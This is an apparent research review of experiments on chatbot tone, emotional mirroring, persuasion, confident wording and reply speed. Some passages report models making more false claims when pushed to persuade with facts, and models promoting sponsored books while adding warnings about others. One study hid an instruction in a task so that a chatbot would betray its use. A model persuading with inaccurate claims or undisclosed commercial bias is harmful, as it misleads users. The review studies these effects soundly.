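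Earlier experiments on matching a chatbot's personality to the user's had mixed results. According to Rahman and Desai's review, one found that customers engaged more with a service chatbot whose extraversion matched theirs. Another found that people preferred an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own, and a test of a text-based health assistant found no benefit from matching. A further experiment found that most people disliked disagreeable chatbots, regardless of how agreeable they were themselves. Basic pleasantness may therefore matter more than a matching personality, at least when the chatbot is disagreeable.

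Emoji make text more expressive, but they can also put people off. *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment by Jihye Lee and colleagues with 394 people in the United States and 401 in China. Each participant read a transcript of someone discussing a mental health problem with ChatGPT, with or without emoji in the chatbot's replies. Americans thought the information was worse when the replies contained emoji. When the person in the transcript was sharing painful feelings, emoji also made Americans less willing to use the chatbot themselves.

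Emoji made no measurable difference to the Chinese participants, but many of them had already given ratings near the top of the scale, which may have hidden a small improvement. Participants in both countries were judging somebody else's conversation. A distressed person who receives a smiling emoji from a chatbot might react more strongly than an observer, or might be too preoccupied to notice it.

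### When cheerfulness and sympathy backfire

Companies often advise human staff to be cheerful with customers. Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang investigated whether the same advice suits chatbots. In *Bots with Feelings* (2022), they argue that a service chatbot's positive emotion may lift customers' moods through emotional contagion, but may also clash with their expectations of a machine. Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) explains that customers do not expect machines to have emotions and can react badly when a chatbot displays them.

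These two effects could cancel out. Suppose a chatbot's cheerfulness adds half a point to a customer's rating by improving her mood and subtracts half a point by seeming out of place. An experiment that measured only her rating would find no effect, even though the tone had affected her. Across their studies, the researchers found that expressing positive emotion helped less than they had anticipated, and that whether it helped or hurt depended on the kind of relationship customers expected. For example, a cheerful chatbot might please someone who enjoys chatting with shop staff but irritate someone who only wants a refund.

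The same three researchers later tested sympathy. University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026) describes their article in *MIS Quarterly*, "Bots with Empathy", which reports three experiments, including some conversations with a live language model. The chatbots acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions, much as a human employee might say "I share your frustration". Customers often responded with reactance, disliking the idea that a machine could recognise and respond to their emotions. This discomfort made the chatbot seem less competent and lowered customers' satisfaction and their ratings of the service. The university reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear whether sympathy lowered satisfaction more than friendliness raised it for NAVI.

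Customers may dislike emotional chatbots because they don't expect a chatbot to show emotion or because they feel intruded on, and these explanations suggest different predictions. If the emotion is merely unexpected, any display of it could cause dislike, including a cheerful "I'm so happy to help!", and the dislike should fade as such chatbots become common. If customers dislike having a machine read their feelings, cheerfulness should be fairly harmless, but "I can tell you're upset" should annoy them. Familiarity might not reduce that annoyance, and a chatbot that guessed their feelings more accurately might seem even more intrusive. An experiment could compare reactions to the two sentences among people who had used emotional chatbots often and people who had not.

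Intrusion also helps explain why some warm phrases work better than others. Cox and colleagues' polite chatbot told some users that it respected their choice, which left them in control, and they felt less threat to their freedom. A chatbot that describes a customer's frustration claims to know something private about her, which gives her a reason to feel watched, even though both remarks would be considerate coming from a person.

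Circumstances probably matter too. NAVI's users were looking for a building in a game, whereas customers complaining about poor service were already upset with the company. A customer may feel she is being offered sympathy instead of a refund, particularly if the chatbot cannot give her one. Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée (2025), in *Empathic chatbots*, call artificial empathy a "double-edged sword" and describe earlier evidence of its benefits as mixed. The customer service experiments fit that description, and they do not support adding sympathetic phrases to every reply to a complaint.

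### Mood, mirroring and carry-over

Researchers sometimes use the term "emotional contagion" for three different processes between people and chatbots. A chatbot's tone may change the user's mood, the chatbot may echo the emotion in the user's messages, or the way a user treats the chatbot may affect how she later treats other people.

Only experiments that vary the chatbot's tone can test its effect on mood. The experiments above make it likely that an unpleasant chatbot leaves people feeling worse than a pleasant one, but they do not show that users come to feel the emotion the chatbot expresses. The friendly version of NAVI used more positive words than the direct one, yet its users did not generally write more positively. Within each version, users tended to use more positive words in conversations where the chatbot did too (a correlation of 0.41 for the direct version and 0.26 for the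 friendly one), but this may be because cheerful users drew more cheerful replies.

The evidence that chatbots echo users' emotions comes mostly from companion apps, where people chat with an artificial friend or partner. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, extracted conversations from more than 30,000 screenshots that users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI had posted on Reddit. A classifier scored each message for eight emotions on a scale from 0 to 1. The emotion in the chatbots' replies rose with the emotion in users' messages, most strongly for joy. When the joy in a user's message was 0.3 higher, the joy in the reply was about 0.1 higher on average (a slope of 0.33). The slopes for sadness (0.17) and anger (0.11) were smaller. Overall, the chatbots expressed more joy and less anger than users.

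For seven of the eight emotions, the user was usually the first to write a strongly emotional message, which suggests that the chatbots were mostly following the user. But a typical screenshot contained only about five turns, and the conversation may have begun well before it, so the first emotional message shown could have been a reply to an earlier one from the chatbot. Both sides might also use sad words because they are discussing a funeral or acting out a tragic scene. Because people tend to post unusual or extreme exchanges, the sample is weak evidence about ordinary chats.

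Chu and colleagues provide good evidence that companion chatbots' words match users' words in the conversations people choose to share. They suggest that this matching creates an illusion of intimacy, but they did not measure whether it changed anyone's feelings. Testing that would require an experiment that gave some users a chatbot that matched their emotions and others one that did not.

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, studied whether the tone people take with a chatbot carries over into their messages to humans. They recruited 200 Americans who supervised employees and randomly assigned them to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while it helped them with two tasks. The participants then wrote an email, without AI help, to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten an important product test. The researchers hid an instruction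 in the task to use the word "oblivious", which a chatbot would follow if someone pasted the task into it. They discarded 19 emails that contained the word.

Two raters who did not know which group each writer was in scored 151 emails from 1 to 5. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT scored 2.21 for negative emotion, compared with 1.38 for people who had praised it, a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. They also scored higher for hostility (2.08 against 1.21) and disappointment (2.78 against 1.61). Bernays and colleagues do not report a difference between either group and the neutral one, so blaming a chatbot may make people harsher, praising it may make them kinder, or both.

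A lingering mood is one possible explanation, but the raters scored the emails, not how the participants felt. The participants who blamed ChatGPT had just practised telling it to be ashamed of poor work before writing to someone who had done poor work, so they may have reused the phrasing without feeling any worse. The researchers report no similar effect among participants who had expressed anger, which is surprising if a hostile mood was responsible. Politeness also failed to carry over in a study that Cox and colleagues cite, where requiring people to say "please" to a voice assistant made them behave less politely. One experiment in which people were told to blame a chatbot does not establish that a person's usual way of talking to chatbots spreads to colleagues.

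### Did anyone measure arousal?

None of these experiments used skin conductance, heart rate or facial muscle activity to compare users' reactions to different tones. Cox and colleagues relied on participants' ratings of emotions such as anger and surprise, and found that polite messages reduced both. This suggests that politeness is calming, since both emotions usually involve high arousal, but participants did not rate arousal itself.

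Tadić and colleagues calculated arousal scores from the users' words. Their program looked up words in a dictionary of 1,034 common terms that people had previously rated for arousal from 1 to 9. "Shark", for example, scores 7.16 and "victory" scores 6.63. Users' messages to the negative bot scored lower for arousal but contained more angry words than their messages to the positive bot.

Enthusiastic words can also score high for arousal, which may explain the apparent contradiction. A user who stops writing them may lower her average score even if she is furious. The researchers interpreted the scores as a sign that users became passive and did not try to retaliate. Bodily measurements could have helped show whether those users were calm or quietly getting angrier.

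## Does wording style make a chatbot more persuasive when its arguments stay the same?

Wording style seems to change people's opinions much less than facts and reasons do. Few experiments have tested this properly, though, because a chatbot told to write in a different style usually makes different arguments too. The clearest effects come from how confident a chatbot sounds, but these are partly due to content, since readers learn from "I'm not sure" that the answer may be wrong.

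### Why facts seem to matter most

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that content matters. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about an issue. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

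For each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to use stories, appeal to the user's moral values (moral reframing), draw out the user's own experiences (deep canvassing), or focus on facts and evidence. The fact-heavy instruction worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic one. The next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by only 1.37 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

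The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which they call information density. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The correlation between information density and persuasion across strategies was 0.77, but because there were only eight strategies, the plausible range was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

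Across all the experimental conditions, which also varied the model and its training, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Among models that companies had already trained for general use, it explained 75%. Both percentages refer to differences between versions of the chatbot, not to differences between people in how much they changed their minds.

The fact-heavy instruction also made the models less accurate. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for that version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The false claims were probably a by-product rather than the cause of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

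A later paper by some of the same researchers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the fact-heavy strategy against skilled people, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Nobody told participants whether they were typing to a person or a machine. Many of the debaters returned for a second experiment after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. That experiment also included an AI limited to roughly a debater's message length and writing speed.

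| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before each message | Persuasive effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | (the baseline) |

The restriction cut the AI's fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and eliminated its advantage over the coached debaters. It also lowered participants' ratings, by about 11.8 points out of 100 each, for how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned. Ratings of how well the partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by 6.8 and 6.4 points.

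Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims a group made closely predicted how persuasive it was ($R^2 = 0.89$). Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and people shrank to about one point and was no longer statistically significant. If the polish or friendliness of the AI's prose had itself accounted for much of its persuasive effect, the AI should have kept a clear advantage.

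### What the claim counts leave open

Neither set of experiments held the facts constant and changed only the style. A model that tells stories has less room for statistics, so comparing it with a fact-heavy model mostly tests the effect of content. The results show that adding claims is a good way to persuade, but not whether the same claims would persuade better in warm prose than in flat prose.

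The restricted AI poses a similar problem because its messages were shorter and slower as well as less informative. Length is probably not the main explanation, since the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words when the researchers analysed both together. But we can't tell whether the delay mattered, because no group received the full 37 claims at a debater's pace.

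Even controlling length took some effort. Models only loosely followed an instruction to write a certain number of words, so the researchers reset the target each day:

$$\ell_t = \frac{E - p_t M_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $E$ is the debaters' average message length, $p_t$ is the share of the planned conversations already collected, $M_t$ is the model's average length so far, and $\ell_t$ is the new target. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target would be 45 words. An experimenter could use the same method to make warm and neutral replies equally long, but controlling which claims appear in them would be harder.

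Dense information may also persuade partly by signaling competence. A customer given nine reasons for a shop's 30-day refund limit might weigh each one, or she might barely read them and conclude that a shop with so many reasons must know what it is doing. In the second case, the number of reasons influences her much as a confident voice might.

The researchers say their data cannot rule this out. They found that participants were poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied. But participants may still have considered the claims, because someone who believes a false claim has as much reason to be persuaded by it as by a true one.

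The lasting effects weakly suggest that people did think about the AI's arguments. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, but after five to ten months the AI retained 14% of its original effect and the human persuaders 5%. The comparison is imprecise because both had little effect left by then, with the AI's down from 12.9 points to 1.9. A better test would give some people nine strong reasons and others nine weak ones. If both sets persuaded equally well, people would be responding to the number of reasons rather than their quality.

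The fact-heavy instruction does not help every model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tried the same instruction with four models in an experiment with 12,988 people. On immigration, chatbots raised support for their side by 19.6 percentage points with the instruction and 21.0 with a plain request to persuade. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. GPT-4.1 did worse with the instruction, at 12.7 points compared with 17.1.

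Some models may already fill their replies with facts, so asking for more adds little, but that would not explain why GPT-4.1 became less persuasive. An instruction to use facts does not guarantee that a model will use more of them, so the GPT-4.1 result would count against the importance of information only if the model made more claims under the instruction and still persuaded fewer people.

### Removing the niceties or the facts

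Another approach is to start with a persuasive chatbot and remove one feature at a time. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence against their particular reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The chatbot was polite and empathetic as well as knowledgeable, so its manner might have been responsible.

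A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, compared eight versions of the dialogue among 1,297 people. The effect persisted when the AI was concise, when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, and when participants knew it wanted to change their minds. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. According to NZ Herald, David Rand said that factual correction "without the niceties" had worked just as well.

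With about 160 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller effect from the niceties. The model also wrote new replies in each conversation, so the polite and blunt versions did not necessarily give the same evidence. Even so, removing the evidence made so much more difference than removing the niceties that politeness is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

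Facts may be less essential in politics than in debunking. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which telling a model to argue without facts or evidence reduced its persuasive effect by more than half. The remaining effect is a rough upper limit on what style could have contributed in that experiment. Style probably contributed less, because a chatbot can still give reasons without facts, such as by appealing to fairness or pointing out a contradiction.

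### Personality, warmth and donations

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) examined people's impressions of a chatbot separately from their decisions. They had 360 people spend three minutes with a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had eight versions, whose language was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

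Donations did not differ significantly among the eight versions of the chatbot (*p* = 0.07). Pessimistic versions raised slightly more than optimistic ones, but the difference was borderline (*p* = 0.05) and accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations. By contrast, the version accounted for about 18% of the variation in how pleasant users felt, and pessimistic language made them feel worse. Users' reported arousal did not differ significantly among versions.

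Participants donated €0.97 more for each additional point of trust in the chatbot and €0.92 more for each additional point of perceived competence. Pessimistic language lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37. If trust and perceived competence had caused the differences in donations, pessimistic chatbots should have raised about €0.55 less per person than optimistic ones, but they raised slightly more. Ratings that predict which people will give more can therefore be a poor guide to which message will raise more money.

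Sadness about the animals might have offset the loss of trust, but tone was not the only cause of that sadness. The pessimistic chatbots had instructions to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope, while the optimistic ones described successes. The rational chatbots cited statistics, and the emotional ones told personal stories. Because the appeals differed in content as well as tone, the experiment did not isolate the effect of wording.

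The lack of a difference between authoritative and submissive chatbots is also weak evidence. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% correctly identified which kind they had met. When a submissive chatbot was also optimistic, fewer than a quarter recognised it as submissive. Optimistic chatbots may have sounded confident even when their phrasing was hesitant.

Warmth has also shown little persuasive benefit. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people judged a flood-risk budget with help from an assistant that was either warm or neutral and either adapted its replies to the user or did not. The neutral assistant that did not adapt was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only adaptation reduced persuasion, while adding both made little difference.

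Length and readability may explain part of this. Once the researchers controlled for them, neither warmth alone nor adaptation alone made a significant difference, although their combined effect remained. The assistant's style also changed participants' confidence in the experts but did not detectably change their decisions. People assessing a budget want an accurate answer, so warmth might matter more for a personal choice.

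*Sensed but Not Told* had a more positive result with a chatbot that adapted to users' heart rate and pupil size. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and discussed their opinions with a chatbot that argued the opposing side. Before they knew about the adaptation, they rated the adaptive chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. Across the whole experiment, participants shifted toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the adaptive chatbot and 12 of 46 with the ordinary one.

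The result is hard to attribute to tone. The adaptive chatbot had instructions to infer the user's state and choose a tone, but it also chose its own arguments and asked fewer questions, and participants discussed a different topic each time. After participants learned about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in their ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, but its advantage in shifting opinions did not clearly change. Because everyone learned about the sensing halfway through, boredom or practice could also have affected the later ratings.

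### Sounding sure

Confidence is easier to vary than personality, because a few words can change how sure an answer sounds. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of confidence on 304 people in the United States. Each person judged 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions, before and after reading an AI's response. The responses varied in detail and expressed low, medium or high confidence, with words such as "might" and "possibly" for low confidence and "clearly" and "without a doubt" for high.

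Participants moved a slider from 0% (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100%, but could not leave it at exactly 50%. The researchers could therefore measure both how far people moved and whether they switched sides. Someone who moves from 20% to 40% after an AI calls a claim true still thinks the claim is probably false, while a smaller move from 45% to 55% is enough to switch sides.

Detailed answers with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident answers also shifted beliefs toward the AI's position, but they led fewer people to switch sides. People who already lean the AI's way may welcome a firm answer, while those who disagree may resent being told there is no doubt. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) similarly says in its guide for scoring chatbot replies that hedging reduces the other person's urge to argue, although this is an assumption behind the scoring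 rather than an experimental result.

Hedging can also make an answer harder to understand. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, participants sometimes moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it supported. This happened more often when the AI expressed low confidence. A hedged answer may persuade fewer people partly because some misunderstand it.

Hedges can strongly affect whether people accept an answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only to the turns they knew an AI partner had gotten wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct, unhedged turns did not change significantly (79% without the hedging system and 74% with it). When the AI itself chose where to hedge, it sometimes hedged correct turns, and people then rated those turns as less likely to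 be right.

These hedges changed the style but also carried useful information, since a person who hears "I'm not sure" only before wrong answers has a good reason to reject those answers. To test the effect of confident wording alone, an experimenter has to assign it without regard to accuracy. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) does this with AI explanations, randomly using words such as "may", "likely" or "definitely" whether or not the explanation contains an error. It summarizes earlier research as showing that confident wording increases trust even in wrong answers.

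Randomly assigning confident wording removes the connection between confidence and accuracy, but participants don't know that. They may reasonably take "definitely" as a sign that the AI has better evidence, just as they would with a person. The experiment can therefore show that people give too much weight to confident words, but it can't show that the words affect them independently of meaning.

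Confident wording does not seem to explain why AI out-persuades people, though the evidence is mixed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared language models with people who had a financial reason to persuade, and found that the models' greater use of emphatic words such as "completely" helped explain their advantage. In the experiments with debaters, however, AI used fewer emphatic words than people, but also fewer hedges, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that adjusting for both did not reduce its advantage.

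In ordinary use, a chatbot's confidence may vary with its purpose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models instructed to promote sponsored books used superlatives and emotional language far more often for those books than for others (a gap of 96 percentage points). They added caveats and warnings far more often for the other books (a gap of 55 points). A shopper who avoids a book because it "may feel slow" is responding to both hesitant wording and a criticism.

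### Emotional wording and sentence rhythm

There is little evidence that emotional language generally makes text more persuasive. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* found no significant relationship between the emotional content of messages and their persuasive effect. That comparison is correlational, so it could have missed an advantage for emotional wording if the more emotional messages also had weaker arguments.

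*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) uses a more controlled design, in which a language model rewrites an argument to evoke stronger or weaker emotions. The study then compares how the original and the rewrite each rank for convincingness against the same third argument. If the original ranks above the third argument and the calmer rewrite ranks below it, the emotional wording probably made the difference, provided the rewrite kept all the reasons. However, the study measures how convincing readers find an argument, not whether their own opinions change.

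A search of preprints found no experiment on whether the sentence rhythm of a chatbot's prose changes users' opinions, though a marketing or linguistics journal may have published one. The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of text. In *Echoes of Persuasion*, Guerini, Özbal and Strapparava (2015) reported that pleasing sound patterns play a positive role in persuasive writing. Genç and colleagues cite a study in which repeating a phrase at the start of successive clauses, as in "We need action, we need compassion", was among the best predictors of a text's persuasiveness.

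Repetition could predict persuasion without causing it, because skilled writers may use more repetition and also choose better arguments. The experiments on rhyming proverbs are better evidence that style itself persuades, but a chatbot's answer is much longer than a proverb and rarely rhymes. People may also stop noticing a repeated pattern after several paragraphs, or grow irritated by it.

Testing rhythm would be fairly simple, because researchers can change it almost without changing the content. They could prepare a chatbot's answers in advance, rewrite them with regular or irregular rhythm, check that every fact and hedge remained, and measure participants' opinions before and after. They would need many participants, because the effect of rhythm may be as small as that of a persuasive voice reading a TV review.

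## Does the speed of a reply change how users judge it?

People can judge the same chatbot answer much more harshly when it appears all at once than when they watch it stream. But making a streamed answer take longer doesn't seem to make people judge it more favorably, and long waits make them less likely to ask another question.

### Why speed might matter

A chatbot might seem more competent when it replies quickly. The designers of compar:IA, the French website where visitors compare two anonymous models, expected faster answers to seem more fluent or reliable. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged an algorithm's predictions less accurate when it made them slowly. People tend to think prediction is easy for a computer, so they don't treat its apparent effort as a sign of quality.

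A slow reply might instead suggest careful thought. Psychologists call the habit of judging quality by apparent effort the *effort heuristic*. In a 2004 study by Justin Kruger and colleagues, people rated a poem or painting more highly if they believed it had taken longer to make.

People may also value work more when they can see it happening. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton's *The Labor Illusion* (2011) describes five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People sometimes preferred a site that made them wait while it displayed its work, such as a list of the airlines it was searching, to one that gave identical results instantly. Chen and colleagues explain, however, that when the same display ran for between 10 and 60 seconds, people tended to value the service less as the wait grew. In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* (2015), Buell, Kim and Tsay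 found that customers who could watch employees at work thought the employees put in more effort, and valued the service more. Streaming might have a similar effect if users see it as a sign that the chatbot is working on their question.

Finally, streaming may make an answer easier to read. People can read along when text appears at a comfortable pace, but they may skim if it appears all at once.

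These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | If an answer appears at once instead of streaming | If a streamed answer takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed suggests competence | People judge it at least as well | People judge it worse |
| Time suggests careful thought | People judge it worse | People judge it better |
| Visible work earns credit | People judge it worse | Little change |
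| Streaming is easier to read | People judge it worse | Little change, unless the pace becomes uncomfortable |

### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

To save money, compar:IA randomly chose between generating a fresh answer and replaying a stored one. The site's programmers wanted replays to look like streaming, so they split each stored answer into about fifteen pieces with short pauses between them. But a server fault cut the pauses short, and the median replay finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer. The site had accidentally created an experiment on delivery speed.

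Chen and colleagues analysed 1,005 decisive votes, meaning votes for one answer rather than a tie. In simplified form, they estimated:

$$W = \beta\,(R_{\text{left}} - R_{\text{right}}) + \text{controls}$$

Here $W$ is 1 if the left-hand answer won and 0 if it lost, and each $R$ is 1 if its answer was a replay and 0 if it was fresh. The controls adjust for the prompt, the pair of models and the week. If only the left-hand answer was a replay, the expression in brackets equals 1, so $\beta$ is the change in that answer's chance of winning.

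The estimate was −25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4), so an answer that won half the time when it streamed would win about 24% of the time when it appeared at once.

The comparison of identical texts gave a similar result. Across the 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms, the average text won 57% of its votes when it streamed and 29% when the site replayed it. Visitors could also attach labels to explain their votes, and they used them to criticise the content even though only the delivery had changed. They were 12 points more likely to call the same text superficial when it was a replay, 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, and 23 points less likely to call it complete.

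These figures describe people who chose a winner, but about 77% of the conversations that could have included a replay ended without a final vote. Across all of these conversations, with or without a final vote, a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by 1.5 percentage points, from 11.2%, and raised its chance of losing one by 2.3 points, from 11.0%.

### Could something else explain the penalty?

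Stored answers can be out of date, but the penalty was still 24.7 points after Chen and colleagues removed prompts about dates and current events. Replays and fresh answers also went to similar visitors. When the model and prompt were the same, the two groups had about the same experience with the site and used it at about the same times of day.

Visitors' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers suggest that replays lose partly, but not only, because they look low-effort beside an answer that is still streaming. When both answers were fresh, each received a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay.

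Replays also made ties less common among people who voted, so counting only decisive votes could exaggerate the effect. When the researchers treated a tie as half a win, the penalty fell to 15.9 points, which is still large.

The figures of 57% and 29% are slightly weaker evidence than results from the random draw, because each text had to stream to someone before the site could replay it, and the two sets of visitors might have differed. For the 44 texts whose appearances in the analysis had all been eligible for the random draw, the difference was about the same, at 28 points, though less precise.

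The more serious limitation is the narrow range of questions. The site could replay an answer only if several people typed the same prompt, and ten prompts accounted for 62% of the eligible answers. Many prompts were short questions, such as the capital of France, and schools and universities use the site heavily. Someone asking about a medical decision might pay more attention to the content and less to how it appears. However, the estimated penalty was larger for answers averaging more than 1,500 characters (48 points) than for those under 300 (19 points), although a direct test did not confirm that length made a difference.

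### Careful thought, visible work or easier reading?

The penalty for instant answers is the opposite of what compar:IA's designers expected, but it fits the other three explanations. To test whether extra time suggests careful thought, Chen and colleagues looked at another 324,029 conversations in which both answers streamed. They defined how slow an answer was as:

$$\text{slowness} = \ln(\text{time taken}) - \ln(\text{time expected})$$

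The expected time depended on the model, the month and the length of the reply. A reply that took 40 seconds when 20 were expected had a slowness of about 0.69.

Some kinds of text may still take longer to produce, so the researchers also looked at delays caused by congestion. If a model was unusually slow for other visitors on the same day, a visitor probably waited longer for reasons unrelated to her question. Using only these delays, they estimated that doubling an answer's time changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points. The extra time might have helped or hurt slightly, but any benefit was much smaller than the advantage of streaming over an instant replay.

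Visible work and easier reading are both still possible explanations. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) provides some evidence for easier reading. In the experiment, 297 people imagined writing a story or a business document with an AI tool, which added prepared passages to the text. The researchers randomly paired the passages with five kinds of display, and participants rated each result from −2 to 2.

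| Display | Comfort | Quality of text | Human-likeness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 words a minute | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 600 words a minute | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 6,000 words a minute | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 600 words a minute, last letter first | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 600 words a minute, letters in random order | −0.31 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

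People rated the text highest at 600 words a minute, which is slightly faster than most people read, and they also found that speed the most comfortable. The researchers had predicted no difference in quality ratings, because they matched speeds and texts at random. Visible work alone doesn't explain the ratings, because the slowest display kept the tool busy the longest but didn't score highest, and the backwards display scored lower than the ordinary one at the same speed. The backwards display's low score suggests that readability matters, although some participants may have thought the tool was broken.

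Participants' comments support both explanations. Many described reading along with the text, but one said the slow display created "an illusion that the computer is using more power". *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a test in which readers adjusted the speed of a children's story and a passage about economics. The speeds they preferred varied from person to person.

The effects of speed in this experiment were much smaller than the penalty on compar:IA. Quality ratings for 600 and 6,000 words a minute differed by 0.14 points, and trust did not differ significantly among the three displays that ran in the normal order.

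Voting may magnify small differences, because a visitor who has to pick a winner between two chatbots that both correctly name Paris may have little to go on except how the answers appeared. But that would not explain why the penalty was at least as large for long answers, which usually differ more. It also would not apply to the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where participants judged one passage at a time.

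Chen and colleagues propose a test to distinguish between the remaining explanations. Everyone would see the same answer on the same schedule, but half would learn that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model does. This information should weaken streaming's advantage if users take it as a sign of effort, but not if streaming is just easier to read.

### Waiting for the first word

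Unlike a slow stream, a pause before an answer starts leaves the user with nothing to read. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply, then streamed the answer at the same speed in every group. Participants completed three tasks, such as inventing a slogan or advising a distracted colleague, and then rated the answers out of 7.

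Participants rated answers as less thoughtful when they arrived after 2 seconds (5.76) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). They also rated answers as less useful after 2 seconds (6.19) than after 9 (6.44), while the usefulness ratings after 20 seconds did not clearly differ from either. Trust, frustration and the number of prompts participants wrote did not change significantly.

The result for thoughtfulness supports the idea that users can take a pause as a sign of deliberation. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing. But others worried about a fault, including one who said the 20-second wait "made me question if my internet cut off".

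The difference in thoughtfulness was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations. The evidence for a difference in usefulness is weaker (*p* = 0.028), because the researchers tested seven ratings and one could easily have reached that level by chance. The chatbot also wrote its answers live, so the wording was not identical across the three groups.

The researchers excluded 63 people whose typical delay was more than 20% longer than intended. An extra half-second was enough to exclude someone from the 2-second group but not from the 20-second group. The groups may therefore have differed slightly in ways other than the delay, such as the quality of their internet connections.

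In spoken conversation, much shorter delays can make users judge a chatbot more harshly. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues had 54 people talk to nine characters in virtual reality, including a hotel receptionist and a shop manager. The characters took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to reply. When nothing filled the silence, people found the slowest characters less engaging and less competent than the fastest, felt more uncomfortable with them, and were less willing to talk to them again. Of the 54 participants, 33 named a character with the longest delay as their least favourite, compared with the 18 expected by chance.

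Some characters filled the delay by touching their chin and saying something like "Hmm, let's see...". At the two longer delays, this made people feel that a proper reply came sooner, but it did not clearly improve ratings of the character's competence or people's willingness to talk to it again at any delay. Appearing to think therefore does not always make users rate a character more highly, at least when the task is as simple as hotel check-in.

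The medium and the task may explain why a 9-second delay helps a text chatbot but a 6.5-second delay harms a virtual receptionist. People usually reply to each other within a second when they speak, so a long silence suggests that something has gone wrong. They are more used to waiting for a written answer. Writing a slogan may also seem to deserve more thought than providing a room key.

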